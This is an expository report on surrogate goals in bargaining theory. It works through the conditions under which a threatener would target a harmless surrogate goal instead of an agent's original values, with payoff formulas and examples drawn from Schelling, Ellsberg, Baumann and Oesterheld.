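# The threatener-indifference condition: when carried-out threats fall on a surrogate goal instead of an agent's original values

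## Threats, carried-out threats and surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that anyone who wants to coerce it can threaten something harmless. The agent keeps its original values but also comes to care about some event that does no damage by those values. If a threatener then targets the surrogate goal and carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing that it originally valued. Most writing on surrogate goals concerns artificial agents, because a designer can set an AI system's goals, while people have trouble choosing their own. A surrogate goal works only if it meets the threatener-indifference condition, which is that the threatener expects the same payoff from a threat against the surrogate goal as from a threat against the original values.

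### What counts as a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) distinguished threats by the threatener's own preferences. A threatener announces that if the other party does the wrong thing, he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do" when the moment comes. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A threat is a conditional promise that burdens its maker when it fails, whereas an ordinary promise burdens its maker when it works.

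Schelling rejected the view, held by some game theorists, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener. In his example, a man threatens to blow his brains out over somebody's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. Whether he gets the toast depends on whether the listener thinks he has arranged matters so that he must go through with the threat, not on who would be hurt more.

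Threats can be hard to distinguish from trades. Suppose two people have $10,000 each, and one can press a button that destroys all of the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000 not to press it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which gives this example, points out that the payoffs have the same structure as haggling over the gains from a trade, since any deal leaves both people better off than the worst case. The difference lies in the default, roughly what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion makes the victim choose between two outcomes that are both worse. The essay acknowledges that the notion is vague. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if the person it binds is a pure egoist who would by default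 have walked past.

Plain aggression lacks the condition. An army that seizes a province uses force, whereas a threatener holds force in reserve and hopes never to use it. Surrogate goals help only against people for whom the harm is a means to something else, because someone who simply wants a person dead has no reason to accept a substitute.

### When a target should give in

The classic treatment of the victim's problem is Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), which he gave as a lecture in Boston in March 1959. In its simplified model, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts the response or punishes the victim.

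Ellsberg's leading case was a New York bank teller who was passed a note by a "little old lady". The note said that her glass held acid, and that she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with banknotes. He handed over $3,420. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman explains the logic with illustrative numbers. Suppose the victim loses 20 by complying, 0 by resisting without being punished, and 100 by resisting and being punished. The victim should then comply if the chance of punishment is above one in five, and otherwise resist. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he used the same term for the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet planners would be indifferent between striking and waiting.

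The rule generalises easily. Write R for the value of the demand (for simplicity, the same to both sides), T for the harm that the carried-out threat does to the target, and e for the chance that the threatener carries it out after a refusal. Giving in costs R for certain. Refusing costs e × T on average. So the target should concede when

R < e × T,

or, what comes to the same thing, when e is greater than R/T.

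Schelling reached this threshold when he asked how far a threatener could scale down a threat, by leaving its execution partly to chance, before it stopped working. In his example, the target gets 1 by defying the threatener unpunished, 0 by complying, and −X if punished, so the threat works when the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). Compared with unpunished defiance, the target is 1 worse off if it complies and 1 + X worse off if it is punished, so Schelling's fraction is R/T.

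The rule also explains why the teller paid so quickly. The economics writer Tim Harford, in a column that the investment site InvestSMART republished as *The art of blackmail* (2013), observes that the woman had nothing to gain from throwing the acid except a longer sentence; once refused, her best move was to pick up the glass and look for another bank. That argues for a low e. But the money was not the teller's own, so his R was close to zero, and with acid on the other side of the scale almost any doubt about her sanity was enough. (When police arrested her during a later attempt, the glass held tap water.)

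The more a victim would lose by complying, the harder the threatener has to work to make the threat plausible. Ellsberg listed four techniques for doing this: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and being or appearing irrational.

The examples from here on use figures invented for this report. Let R be 100, T be 1,000, and c, the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, be 40. Let e be 0.5, so that a refusal leads to execution half the time. The target then loses 500 on average by refusing and 100 by giving in. The critical risk is only 0.1, so a target who knew these figures and cared about nothing else would always concede.

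### Why threats get carried out all the same

Real targets do refuse, and threateners do sometimes follow through, although both sides would have done better with almost any settlement.

One reason threats are carried out is that neither side can see how much the other is willing to bear. In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland to protect Leningrad: a naval base at Hankö, a revised border on the Karelian isthmus, and islands in the Gulf of Finland. According to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find the Finns' breaking point, at one point going through a map island by island. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Each side in such a negotiation has reason to exaggerate its resolve, so talking reveals little. Stalin thought the Finns would not dare to fight and barely moderated his demands.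 The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded.

The invasion was partly conquest, since it also took territory, so it is not a pure case of a carried-out threat. But it shows how the failure happens. A coercer who knew the target's limit would demand exactly that much, but one who has to guess tends to demand more, and each increase raises the risk of refusal.

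Schelling lists more mundane ways a threat can fail. The threatener may have misread the target's preferences. He may have committed himself but failed to communicate this, so the target thinks he is bluffing. The target may be unable to comply for a reason the threatener doesn't know. Or the target may have already committed to refusing, without the threatener learning of it in time. In that last case, both have committed themselves in order to win, and neither can now back out.

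A target who pays one extortionist also shows others that he will pay, so meeting a $10,000 demand may cost him far more than $10,000. In terms of the rule, R is then larger than the sum demanded, and refusing makes sense more often. A threatener who backs down makes his next threat less credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that the reputational effects of extortion are on balance bad for the extortionist, because other people stop cooperating with him, but says this is far from clear. If the two agents could read each other's source code, that would not obviously help the target. He might commit to refusing, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might never make the threat, but it is just as plausible that the threatener would commit first and the target, foreseeing that, would pay.

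Let q be the chance that the target gives in, and set it at 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the chance that the target refuses because of misjudgements, prior commitments or reputational worries, which the simple rule leaves out. A threat then has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of being carried out, and the average damage per threat is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. This damage to the original values from carried-out threats is *realized harm*. It excludes what the target loses by giving in, which averages 0.6 × 100 = 60.

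### The platinum sphere

Surrogate goals are meant to remove the 200 and leave everything else unchanged. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the standard illustration. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays. Before he does, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. She hopes that Bob will then threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and Bob carries out that threat, he creates a useless sphere that horrifies Alice, but she is still alive.

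Platinum spheres of that size do not occur by accident, so a goal this specific never interferes with Alice's original goals in ordinary life. Baumann thinks it even more elegant to make the goal dormant, so that Alice minds such a sphere only if someone creates it as the result of a threat. That requires a reliable way to recognise threats, and, as the trouble with defaults suggests, nobody has an easy way to distinguish them from offers of trade.

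An AI agent may make decisions for a person or firm, called its principal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the principal's business unless the business leaves the local market. The principal instructs the agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to get the rival what it wants, but the principal is not harmed if the agent refuses and the rival burns the money.

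A surrogate goal does not stop extortion. Baumann states that Alice may still hand over her money, because she would now find the sphere dreadful, and that Bob may become more powerful with what he takes. In the invented figures, if every threat moves to the sphere and Alice responds as she would have before, her average loss by her original values falls from 260 to 60.

Alice could save the 60 too by refusing all threats, but Baumann worries that this policy would make threateners worse off and so give them a reason to punish people for adopting it. The punishment would fall on the original values. He calls such a change threatener-hostile. A threatener-friendly change makes Alice a more attractive victim, which invites more threats. He would like a surrogate goal to be threatener-neutral, so that threatening her is as attractive as it was before. He concedes that the argument against hostile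 measures is not conclusive. Oesterheld and colleagues see another advantage in leaving the bargaining position unchanged, which is that the principal need not estimate how likely a threat is, as it would have to if it meant to buy the threatener off in advance.

### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works to prevent large-scale suffering. Baumann, who credits a conversation with Oesterheld, published the first post on the subject in 2017 and, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, coined the name. Oesterheld later formalized the idea as a kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off.

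Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, independently had a similar idea. His main concern was that an error could flip the sign of an AI system's goals, so that it would pursue whatever it was built to avoid. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) considered giving the system a "honeypot" by making it regard the writing of a certain meaningless string of characters on paper as the worst possible event. A system with its sign flipped would then fill the universe with slips of paper bearing that string, and an extortionist would threaten to write it.

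Yudkowsky concluded that this would not work, because the system would notice that the event was likely to happen only because the system wanted to avoid it, and would leave that goal out of any successor it built. Baumann accepts that the incentive to drop such a goal exists. He adds that Alice, who now cares about preventing spheres, might be tempted to protect that goal with another surrogate. He suggests that she commit herself to making no further changes, perhaps by caring about keeping her new goals for their own sake. He grants that it is unclear how to build in such a commitment, but does not think the problem insurmountable.

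Suppose he is right that Alice's new goal is permanent. Bob can still threaten to kill her, and she wants to live as much as before. He has no interest in platinum, so it is unclear why he would make a threat about the sphere instead.

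## The condition as a comparison of the threatener's two options

Bob wants Alice's money and has no interest in her death. Both threats are ways of getting the money, so he will make whichever one he expects to be worth more to him. To see when a threat about a platinum sphere is worth as much to him as a threat to kill her, we need to work out the value of each.

### What a threat is worth to the threatener

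A threat can end in three ways. If the target gives in, the threatener gains R. If the target refuses, the threatener can either drop the threat and end up where he started, or carry it out and lose c. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on what makes extortion attractive, applies this to the button that destroys another person's $10,000. In the three cases, the button's owner gains $1,000, breaks even or loses $500, respectively.

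Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the threatener's expected payoff. The target gives in with probability q. The threatener pays c only if the target refuses and he then follows through, which has probability (1 − q) × e. So

V = qR − (1 − q)ec.

With the earlier figures (the base case from here on), the threatener gains an average of 0.6 × 100 = 60 from concessions and loses an average of 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 8 from carrying out threats, so V is 52.

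The threat can be worth making even if the target usually refuses. With the other figures unchanged, V stays above zero as long as q is above one in six. At exactly one in six, the threatener breaks even, because he gains 100 once in six attempts and loses an average of 20 on each of the other five. The essay on feasibility uses a rougher test, the ratio of what the threatener can gain to what he can lose. The ratio is 2 for the button and 2.5 in the base case, and it would fall to 0.2 if pressing the button cost the woman $5,000 instead of $500. According to the essay, extortion is likely to work well only when the ratio is above 1. This is a rule of thumb, since by the formula even a threat with a ratio of 0.2 is worth making if the target nearly always gives in.

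The harm to the target, T, does not appear in the formula at all. It matters to the threatener only through q, because a target who stands to lose more is more likely to pay. This gives a surrogate goal its opening. If Alice reacts to the sphere as she would to a death threat, Bob loses nothing by swapping one for the other. (A threatener who profits from the harm itself needs an extra term.)

Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat loses the threatener c and gains it nothing. In a single encounter between rational agents who know each other's payoffs, the chance of following through, e, should therefore be zero, and no threat should work. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in its research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative artificial intelligence, names reputation and binding commitments as ways around this argument, and adds that people do carry out threats that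 leave them worse off. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, players typically reject unfair splits at their own expense.

In Baumann's (2019) *Surrogate goals and private information*, by contrast, the threatener's payoff from following through is a number θ that only he knows. It may be positive, for instance if following through helps his reputation, and he follows through exactly when it is not negative. The target knows only the probability that he will follow through, which takes the place of e in the simple rule for giving in. A threatener in this model never loses by following through, so c would be zero or negative whenever he does. The base case describes someone who has bound himself beforehand and would rather not lose the 40 when the moment comes, which is closer to what Schelling meant by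 a threat.

In either version, e affects V in two ways. A threatener who is more likely to follow through incurs c more often, but he also frightens more targets into conceding.

### When the two threats are worth the same

Now let the threatener choose between an original threat and a surrogate threat, marked O and S. He demands the same thing in both cases, so R is the same, and he is indifferent when V_O = V_S, that is, when

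q_O R − (1 − q_O) e_O c_O = q_S R − (1 − q_S) e_S c_S.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to make q, e and c the same for both threats. Each threat is then worth 52. Oesterheld and colleagues built their advertising example this way, since burning the $100 costs the rival as much as spending it.

Equal terms are sufficient for indifference but not necessary. Suppose platinum is expensive and the surrogate threat costs 80 to carry out. If nothing else changes, V_S is 60 − 16 = 44, and the threatener goes back to the original threat. He would be indifferent again if the target gave in to the surrogate threat more often. With c_S at 80, V_S is 100q_S − 40(1 − q_S), which equals 52 when q_S is 92/140, or about 0.657.

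A lower chance of following through could also make up the difference. If the threatener carried out refused surrogate threats only a quarter of the time, he would lose 0.25 × 80 = 20 per refusal, the same as with the original threat. V_S would then be 52 if the target still gave in 60% of the time, which is plausible here because a 25% risk is well above the critical risk of 10%.

Near the base case, raising q by one percentage point is worth 1.2 to the threatener, while lowering c by one unit is worth only 0.2, because he incurs c only one time in five and collects R the rest of the time. He would therefore accept an increase of about 6 in c for one more concession per hundred threats. For a designer who wants to match the two threats, a small difference in how the target responds therefore matters more than a moderate difference in what the threats cost to carry out.

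*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) states the comparison more generally. It combines everything that makes a goal worth threatening into one quantity, the goal's vulnerability, which includes how much the target cares about the goal, the resources needed to carry out the threat and how far third parties would punish it. The threatener targets the surrogate only if its vulnerability gives threats against it a higher expected utility for the threatener than threats against the original goal. A surrogate that is a worse target in one respect can make up for that in another.

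Baumann's version also allows for a threatener who dislikes risk, which a comparison of averages does not. The surrogate threat that costs 80 and succeeds 65.7% of the time is worth the same on average as the original, but its results are more spread out. The threatener wins 100 slightly more often, but loses 80 instead of 40 when the threat fails. A risk-averse threatener would therefore choose the original threat, so V_O = V_S implies indifference only for a threatener who goes by averages. If q, e and c all match, he faces the same gamble either way and is indifferent whatever his attitude to risk.

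### What a deflected threat saves

The realized harm from an original threat, (1 − q)eT, averages 200 in the base case. All of it comes from targets who refuse as a matter of policy when they would concede under the simple rule. If every target followed the rule, no threat would be carried out, and a surrogate goal would prevent no harm.

Very frequent refusal would also end the harm, because the threatener would no longer expect to gain from threats. A threatener who knows q and will not threaten at an expected loss stops once more than five in six targets refuse. Just below that rate, the expected harm per threat is about 417, the maximum for such a threatener under the base figures.

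If the threatener aims at the surrogate goal, the 200 disappears and only the average concession loss of 60 remains. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann gives the improvement as

p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O),

where p is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat and the last factor is the chance that he finds the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out than the original. In the base case p × T is 200. A surrogate that the threatener is certain to prefer saves all of it, one that he prefers half the time saves 100, and one that he never prefers saves nothing.

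The strength of the threatener's preference for the surrogate doesn't affect this saving. An advantage of 0.01 deflects the threat as surely as an advantage of 10, provided he knows about it and acts on it. But a larger advantage is worse for the target, because whatever makes it a more rewarding victim uses up its own resources or invites more threats. A designer would therefore want the smallest advantage that still deflects the threat.

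Even an awkward surrogate can be worth having on these terms. If a target raises q_S to just over 0.657 to compensate the threatener for a cost of 80, its loss from conceding rises from 60 to about 66 per threat, but it avoids 200 in realized harm.

### Concession equivalence

The condition V_O = V_S depends on facts about both the threatener, such as his costs, and the target, but a designer controls only the target. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR, 2026), DiGiovanni states the requirement as a property of the target's policy.

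DiGiovanni defines a surrogate threat as a claim by the threatener that, unless the target meets a demand, he will bring about some outcome that costs him something but costs the target's original goal nothing. A target's policy is *α-concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. When α is only just above 1, DiGiovanni calls the policy simply concession-equivalent. In the notation used here, write q_O(R, e, c) for the chance that the target gives in to an original threat with those features, and q_S(R, e, c) for the same chance with a surrogate threat. The definition then requires that

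q_S(R, e, c) = q_O(R, e, αc)

for every demand R.

The rule for the target's behaviour includes the threatener's costs because a threatener who spends more can usually do more damage. With α = 1, an agent responds to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat of $100 in hostile advertising. With α = 1.01, it responds as it would to a threat of $101 in advertising, so for any original threat, the threatener has a surrogate threat that works just as well and costs slightly less.

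This assumes that threats against the surrogate goal can also vary in severity. Baumann recommended this in his first post on the subject, suggesting that Alice might mind a bigger sphere more than a smaller one. Bob could then make his threat more severe by threatening to create a bigger sphere, whereas if the sphere had a single fixed size, he might add a death threat.

DiGiovanni's argument that such a policy deflects threats is short. Suppose the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat that costs the threatener x as to an original threat that costs him x plus a little. Then he would rather make the surrogate threat, because it wins as often and costs less when it fails. In the notation here, the advantage is

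V_S − V_O = (1 − q) × e × (c_O − c_S).

If α is 1.01 and the original threat costs 40, the matching surrogate threat costs about 39.60. V_S is then 52.08 and V_O is 52, so the threatener gains 0.08 by switching to the surrogate threat, and the target avoids an expected harm of 200.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda reaches the same conclusion with a payoff table. The target chooses between giving in and not giving in, and the threatener between threatening and not threatening. A surrogate goal that is slightly easier to threaten gives the threatener a third option. If the target gives in, the threatener gains the same from either threat, and if the target refuses, he loses less with the surrogate threat. In game-theoretic terms, the surrogate threat weakly dominates the original, and the agenda concludes that a rational threatener would never choose the original.

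The table, however, lets the target choose only whether to give in to threats, not which kind. If it could give in to one kind and refuse the other, the dominance would vanish, because an easier threat that the target ignores is worth less to the threatener than a harder one that it would give in to. The agenda addresses this requirement separately. It says that a target should expect the agent representing it to be as likely to give in as the target itself, and that how to make this precise depends on the formal model.

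If the threat costs less, the threatener might also demand more. DiGiovanni allows for a very small increase in demands, in proportion to the saving. Baumann's 2019 model can be used to estimate the increase. He treats the demand as the outcome of bargaining and uses the Nash solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from settling. The demand is then e(T − c)/2, so a saving of 0.40 in the cost of the threat raises it by 0.5 × 0.40/2, or about 0.10. The rule would not have produced the base case's demand of 100, and Baumann calls his choice of starting point for the bargaining debatable, but the increase is tiny on any similar assumption. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann says that the target needs to make only an infinitesimal concession when neither side has private information. DiGiovanni would set α well above 1 only to compensate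 threateners who doubt the target's word.

The argument holds everything else fixed, including how credible the two threats are and how often the target gives in to original threats. Concession equivalence concerns only how the target's responses to the two kinds of threat compare, so a target that became twice as stubborn towards both would still satisfy it.

### Four notions that come apart

People discussing surrogate goals easily switch between four properties. One is *threatener indifference*, which means that V_O = V_S. It compares two options the threatener has at the same time.

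Baumann uses *threatener-neutrality* to mean that threats against the target are as attractive after it adopts the surrogate goal as they were before. The threatener will pick the better of his options, so the change is neutral when the larger of V_O and V_S afterwards equals V_O beforehand.

The other two properties belong to the target. It *cares equally* about both goals if, by its new values, violating the surrogate is as bad as the harm the original threat would do. It *responds equally* if q_S = q_O.

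All four hold in the base case, where the target minds the surrogate as much as the original harm. Each row below changes the case so that exactly one fails.

| Change from the base case | V_O | V_S | Indifferent | Neutral | Cares equally | Responds equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate threat costs 80 to carry out | 52 | 44 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The target now gives in to either threat 70% of the time | 64 | 64 | yes | no | yes | yes |
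| The target minds the surrogate harm half as much (500) | 52 | 52 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The surrogate threat costs 80, and the target gives in to it 65.7% of the time | 52 | 52 | yes | yes | yes | no |

A surrogate threat that costs 80 is neutral because no threatener would use it. The threatener's payoff from threatening the target is unchanged, and carried-out threats still fall on the target's original values, so neutrality alone does not protect the target.

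Indifference also doesn't determine whether making threats is worthwhile. If a target becomes more willing to give in to threats of both kinds, threatening it becomes more attractive, even though the threatener has no preference between the target's two goals. If the target instead refused nine in ten threats of either kind, each threat would be worth −8, so the threatener would be indifferent between them and make neither. DiGiovanni's agenda has another, more recent before-and-after requirement, partly inspired by Baumann's neutrality. *Foreknowledge independence* requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part in the arrangement.

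Caring half as much makes no difference in the table because the demand is small. By its new values, the target expects to lose 250 if it refuses a surrogate threat, still more than the 100 it would lose by giving in. If the threatener demanded 300, then under the simple rule the target would concede to the original threat, where it expects to lose 500 by refusing, but would refuse the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni's definition covers *any* demand because a test at one level of demand can miss a difference that appears at another.

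Caring equally does not guarantee an equal response either, because the target also weighs how likely the threatener is to follow through. Suppose the target dreads the sphere as much as death but thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone would make one. Its expected loss from refusing is then 50, less than the 100 demanded, so by the simple rule it refuses.

Oesterheld and colleagues reason that because their agent cares equally about the two outcomes, the threatener should be indifferent between them. This inference also requires the two threats to be equally believable, so that the agent responds to both in the same way, and equally bad for the threatener to carry out, so that the same response gives the threatener the same payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues stipulate the second condition by choosing a harmless action that is exactly as bad for the threatener to carry out as the harmful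 one.

An agent can also respond equally to surrogate and ordinary threats without caring about the surrogate goal. In one method, a language model recognises a surrogate threat, such as a threat to burn money, and rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat. It then answers the rewritten version in a fresh context that need not mention surrogate goals. This procedure doesn't make the model dislike burning money. Baumann makes a similar point about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose a whole policy in advance instead of the best action at each moment. If taking threats involving the sphere seriously is the best policy for staying alive, such an agent will do so without changing its values.

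The target's behaviour matters more than its feelings here, because q is the only part of the threatener's payoff that depends directly on what the target does. The formal literature therefore builds on an assumption about behaviour. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, and if both commissions send troops to claim the desert, a devastating war follows. The countries could agree to tell their commissions to send only a leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands in the same circumstances. But if both claim the desert, the result is a harmless quarrel instead of a war.

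Oesterheld and Conitzer don't need to estimate how often the commissions would clash to show that neither country ends up worse off. But they must assume that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) keep that assumption in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, but also let the players burn money or pay each other.

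## Why a tie is not enough, and three ways to break it

When both threats cost the threatener the same and the target responds to both in the same way, V_S equals V_O, and the threatener has no reason to switch from one to the other. In the base case, Bob expects 52 whether he threatens to kill Alice or to make the sphere, so choosing either threat, or tossing a coin between them, is a best choice for him.

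Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that under their own design the threatener "might still threaten the original goal, which is undesirable".

### What an exact tie leaves open

How much a tie saves depends on how Bob chooses when he is indifferent. If he always picks the sphere, the realized harm of 200 per threat disappears. If he tosses a coin, an average of 100 remains, and if he sticks to the death threat, all 200 remains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe a similar gap in research on games where a leader commits first and others respond. That research generally assumes that the followers will play either the best or the worst equilibrium for the leader. For Alice, the best case saves everything and the worst saves nothing. She should probably plan for the worst case, since everybody understands a death threat, while Bob has to learn about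 the sphere before he can use it.

A small error in Alice's estimate of Bob's costs can also turn a tie into a preference for the original threat. Suppose she believes that both threats would cost Bob 40, but killing her would actually cost him 39.9. V_O is then 52.02, and if Bob follows his payoffs exactly, he will always choose the original threat.

A tied surrogate goal still leaves nobody worse off, so it counts as a safe Pareto improvement. But Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an improvement strict only if somebody also has a chance of gaining, and a tie may give nobody that chance.

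Oesterheld and colleagues started with the tied version because they think it is harder to make an agent respond to two kinds of threat in exactly the same way than to make it favour one, since the required behaviour is more complex and specific. They say their methods extend easily to an agent that also gives in less to original threats.

### Making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper

If the surrogate threat costs 39 to carry out instead of 40, V_S is 60 − 0.2 × 39 = 52.2, compared with 52 for the original threat. Bob now has a reason to choose the sphere, and Alice avoids the whole 200. If Bob overlooks the sphere, she is no worse off than before, because she answers death threats as she always did.

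In the introduction to his research agenda, DiGiovanni describes a surrogate goal as one that the agent's successor cares about *slightly more* than the original. Caring more is a less dependable way to break the tie than lowering the cost. Suppose Alice rates the sphere as 1,010 bad and her death as 1,000 bad. Under the simple rule, with e at 0.5, she concedes to demands of up to 505 when threatened with the sphere and up to 500 when threatened with death. Bob is demanding 100, so she concedes to either threat and the tie remains. Caring more helps only if he demands between 500 and 505, or if Alice's chance of giving in rises smoothly with how bad she considers the threatened outcome.

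Making threats cheaper may attract more of them. Suppose bandits rob a caravan at gunpoint, and the caravan commits to treating toy guns exactly like real ones. It resists just as often, and anyone hit by a foam dart lies down and plays dead until the robbery is over. The caravan is no worse off if the bandits keep their real guns, and nobody is killed if they switch to toys. But toy guns are cheap, so a gang that could not afford real guns may now attempt a robbery.

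The caravan could respond by demanding that a toy-gun robbery cost the bandits almost as much as a real one, for instance by taking toy guns seriously only if the bandits also stake some money, which they lose if the caravan resists. If the costs become equal, the tie returns and the bandits may as well bring real guns. The toy-gun robbery therefore has to stay somewhat easier, but then the change is no longer strictly a Pareto improvement, because a caravan that would have been left alone may lose its goods to a gang that came only because of the saving. DiGiovanni likewise calls a surrogate goal with such a margin only an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

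"Almost as costly" and "somewhat easier" are compatible, since both describe a c_S a little below c_O. The important quantity is the number of extra threats that a given margin attracts. Suppose that making any threat has a fixed cost, such as finding a victim and risking arrest, and that this cost is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across potential threateners. Those whose fixed cost is below V make the threat. Raising V from 52 to 52.2 increases the number of threats by about 0.4%. Even a surrogate threat that cost nothing to carry out would raise V only to 60, and the number of threats by 15%, because most of a threat's value comes from the concessions. The increase would be larger if many potential threateners had fixed costs just above 52.

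Baumann dislikes any increase because threats destroy value on balance, so making extortion more rewarding is bad for most agents. But he also imagines threateners teaching their future targets how to set up a surrogate goal, presumably in exchange for making it slightly threatener-friendly. At a gain of 0.2 per threat, a threatener would have to expect a great many threats for the teaching to be worthwhile. A margin this small also works only if Alice knows Bob's costs fairly exactly, and a wider one would make deflection more reliable but weaken her bargaining position.

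### Giving in less often to original threats

Alice can also make the original threat less rewarding and leave the surrogate threat unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest committing the agent to be "slightly or much" less likely to give in to original threats. If q_O falls from 0.6 to 0.55, V_O is 55 − 0.45 × 0.5 × 40 = 46, while V_S stays at 52.

This gives Bob an advantage of 6 for choosing the sphere, thirty times the 0.2 he gains from a cost saving of 1. It doesn't make Alice a more attractive victim, because Bob's best option is worth 52 both before and after she changes her policy. In Baumann's terms, the change is threatener-neutral for anyone who can use the surrogate.

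Alice is worse off if a threatener ignores her surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this might happen, for example out of incompetence, and that the agent would then behave differently towards him for no benefit. If Bob overlooks the sphere and threatens Alice's life, she refuses 45% of the time instead of 40%, and the realized harm rises from 200 to 0.45 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 225. Her expected concessions fall by only 5, so her total expected loss rises from 260 to 280.

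A much smaller cut would still break the tie. If Alice gives in to 598 original threats in a thousand instead of 600, V_O is 51.76 and the harm from an overlooked surrogate is 201. If she refuses every original threat, V_O is −20 and no informed threatener will make one, but an uninformed threatener causes an expected harm of 500. Giving in to fewer original threats therefore gives informed threateners a stronger reason to target the sphere, but it also increases the expected harm from uninformed ones.

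DiGiovanni's requirement of foreknowledge independence guards against a similar danger. One advantage he sees in it is that if other AI systems refuse to take part, the arrangement at least does not backfire by changing how one's own system bargains with them. A target that makes itself more resistant to threats against its original values loses this protection.

#### The risk of punishment

Baumann's worry that threateners will punish people for adopting threatener-hostile changes applies here. The punishment has to deter Alice while she is still deciding whether to change, when she does not yet care about platinum. A threatener must therefore threaten something she already values, such as her life, so the measure meant to protect her original values would expose them to a new threat.

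Oesterheld and Conitzer give a reason to take such punishment seriously when they answer the objection that a player who alone can commit should commit to whatever suits it best, regardless of whether the other side loses. They reply that the other side may already be committed to resisting any "commitment trickery" that leaves it worse off. Many people seem to be committed in this way by their sense of fairness and instinct for retribution, although they can make few other binding commitments. Others may want a reputation for resisting coercion. But Oesterheld and Conitzer expect that a reputation for accepting changes that harm nobody would usually be an advantage.

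The strength of this argument against a lower q_O depends on which threateners would lose from the change. A threatener who can use the surrogate still expects 52, so he has no reason to punish Alice. One who has overlooked the surrogate goal has probably overlooked the new policy too. The threateners who might punish her are those who know about the policy but cannot use the surrogate, perhaps because they have no platinum or do not believe that Alice minds the sphere. Such a threatener loses 6 per threat. If he loses 40 by punishing Alice, as he does by carrying out the original threat, he makes up the loss only if the punishment preserves the old terms for at least seven later threats. Someone who regularly extorts people might therefore punish her, but a one-time extortionist would not.

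Baumann thinks that some hostile measures, such as a firm commitment not to give in or an intrinsic desire to punish extortionists, might turn out to be valuable. He advises introducing the surrogate goal before considering them, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate. Alice would therefore adopt the sphere first, with the two threats tied, and reduce q_O only later. This order helps less if threateners can foresee the reduction, because they can then punish her for adopting the sphere, while her life is still the only thing worth threatening. Cutting q_O could also serve a target that simply wants to resist more, and threateners may suspect that this is the target's real aim.

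### Agreeing to take the original threat off the table

Both remedies make the original threat the worse option but leave it available. If the two sides can make binding agreements, they can remove it altogether.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game, two countries dispute a desert. Each can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. A country always does better with an army, whatever its neighbour does. If only one country has an army, it can invade and get 5, while its neighbour gets −5. So by default both countries arm, and the only thing left to settle is who demands and who yields. Under the agreement, the commissions may not arm and must treat a clash between leaders as a war.

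| What the commissions choose | Payoffs by default, with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | Payoffs the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before. The countries' real payoffs differ only in the first row, where each country loses 3 in the war and is left with 1 after the quarrel.

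Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way. They also need to assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and that deleting such an option does not affect how the commissions play. With this second assumption, Oesterheld and Conitzer can ignore the unarmed options in the default game.

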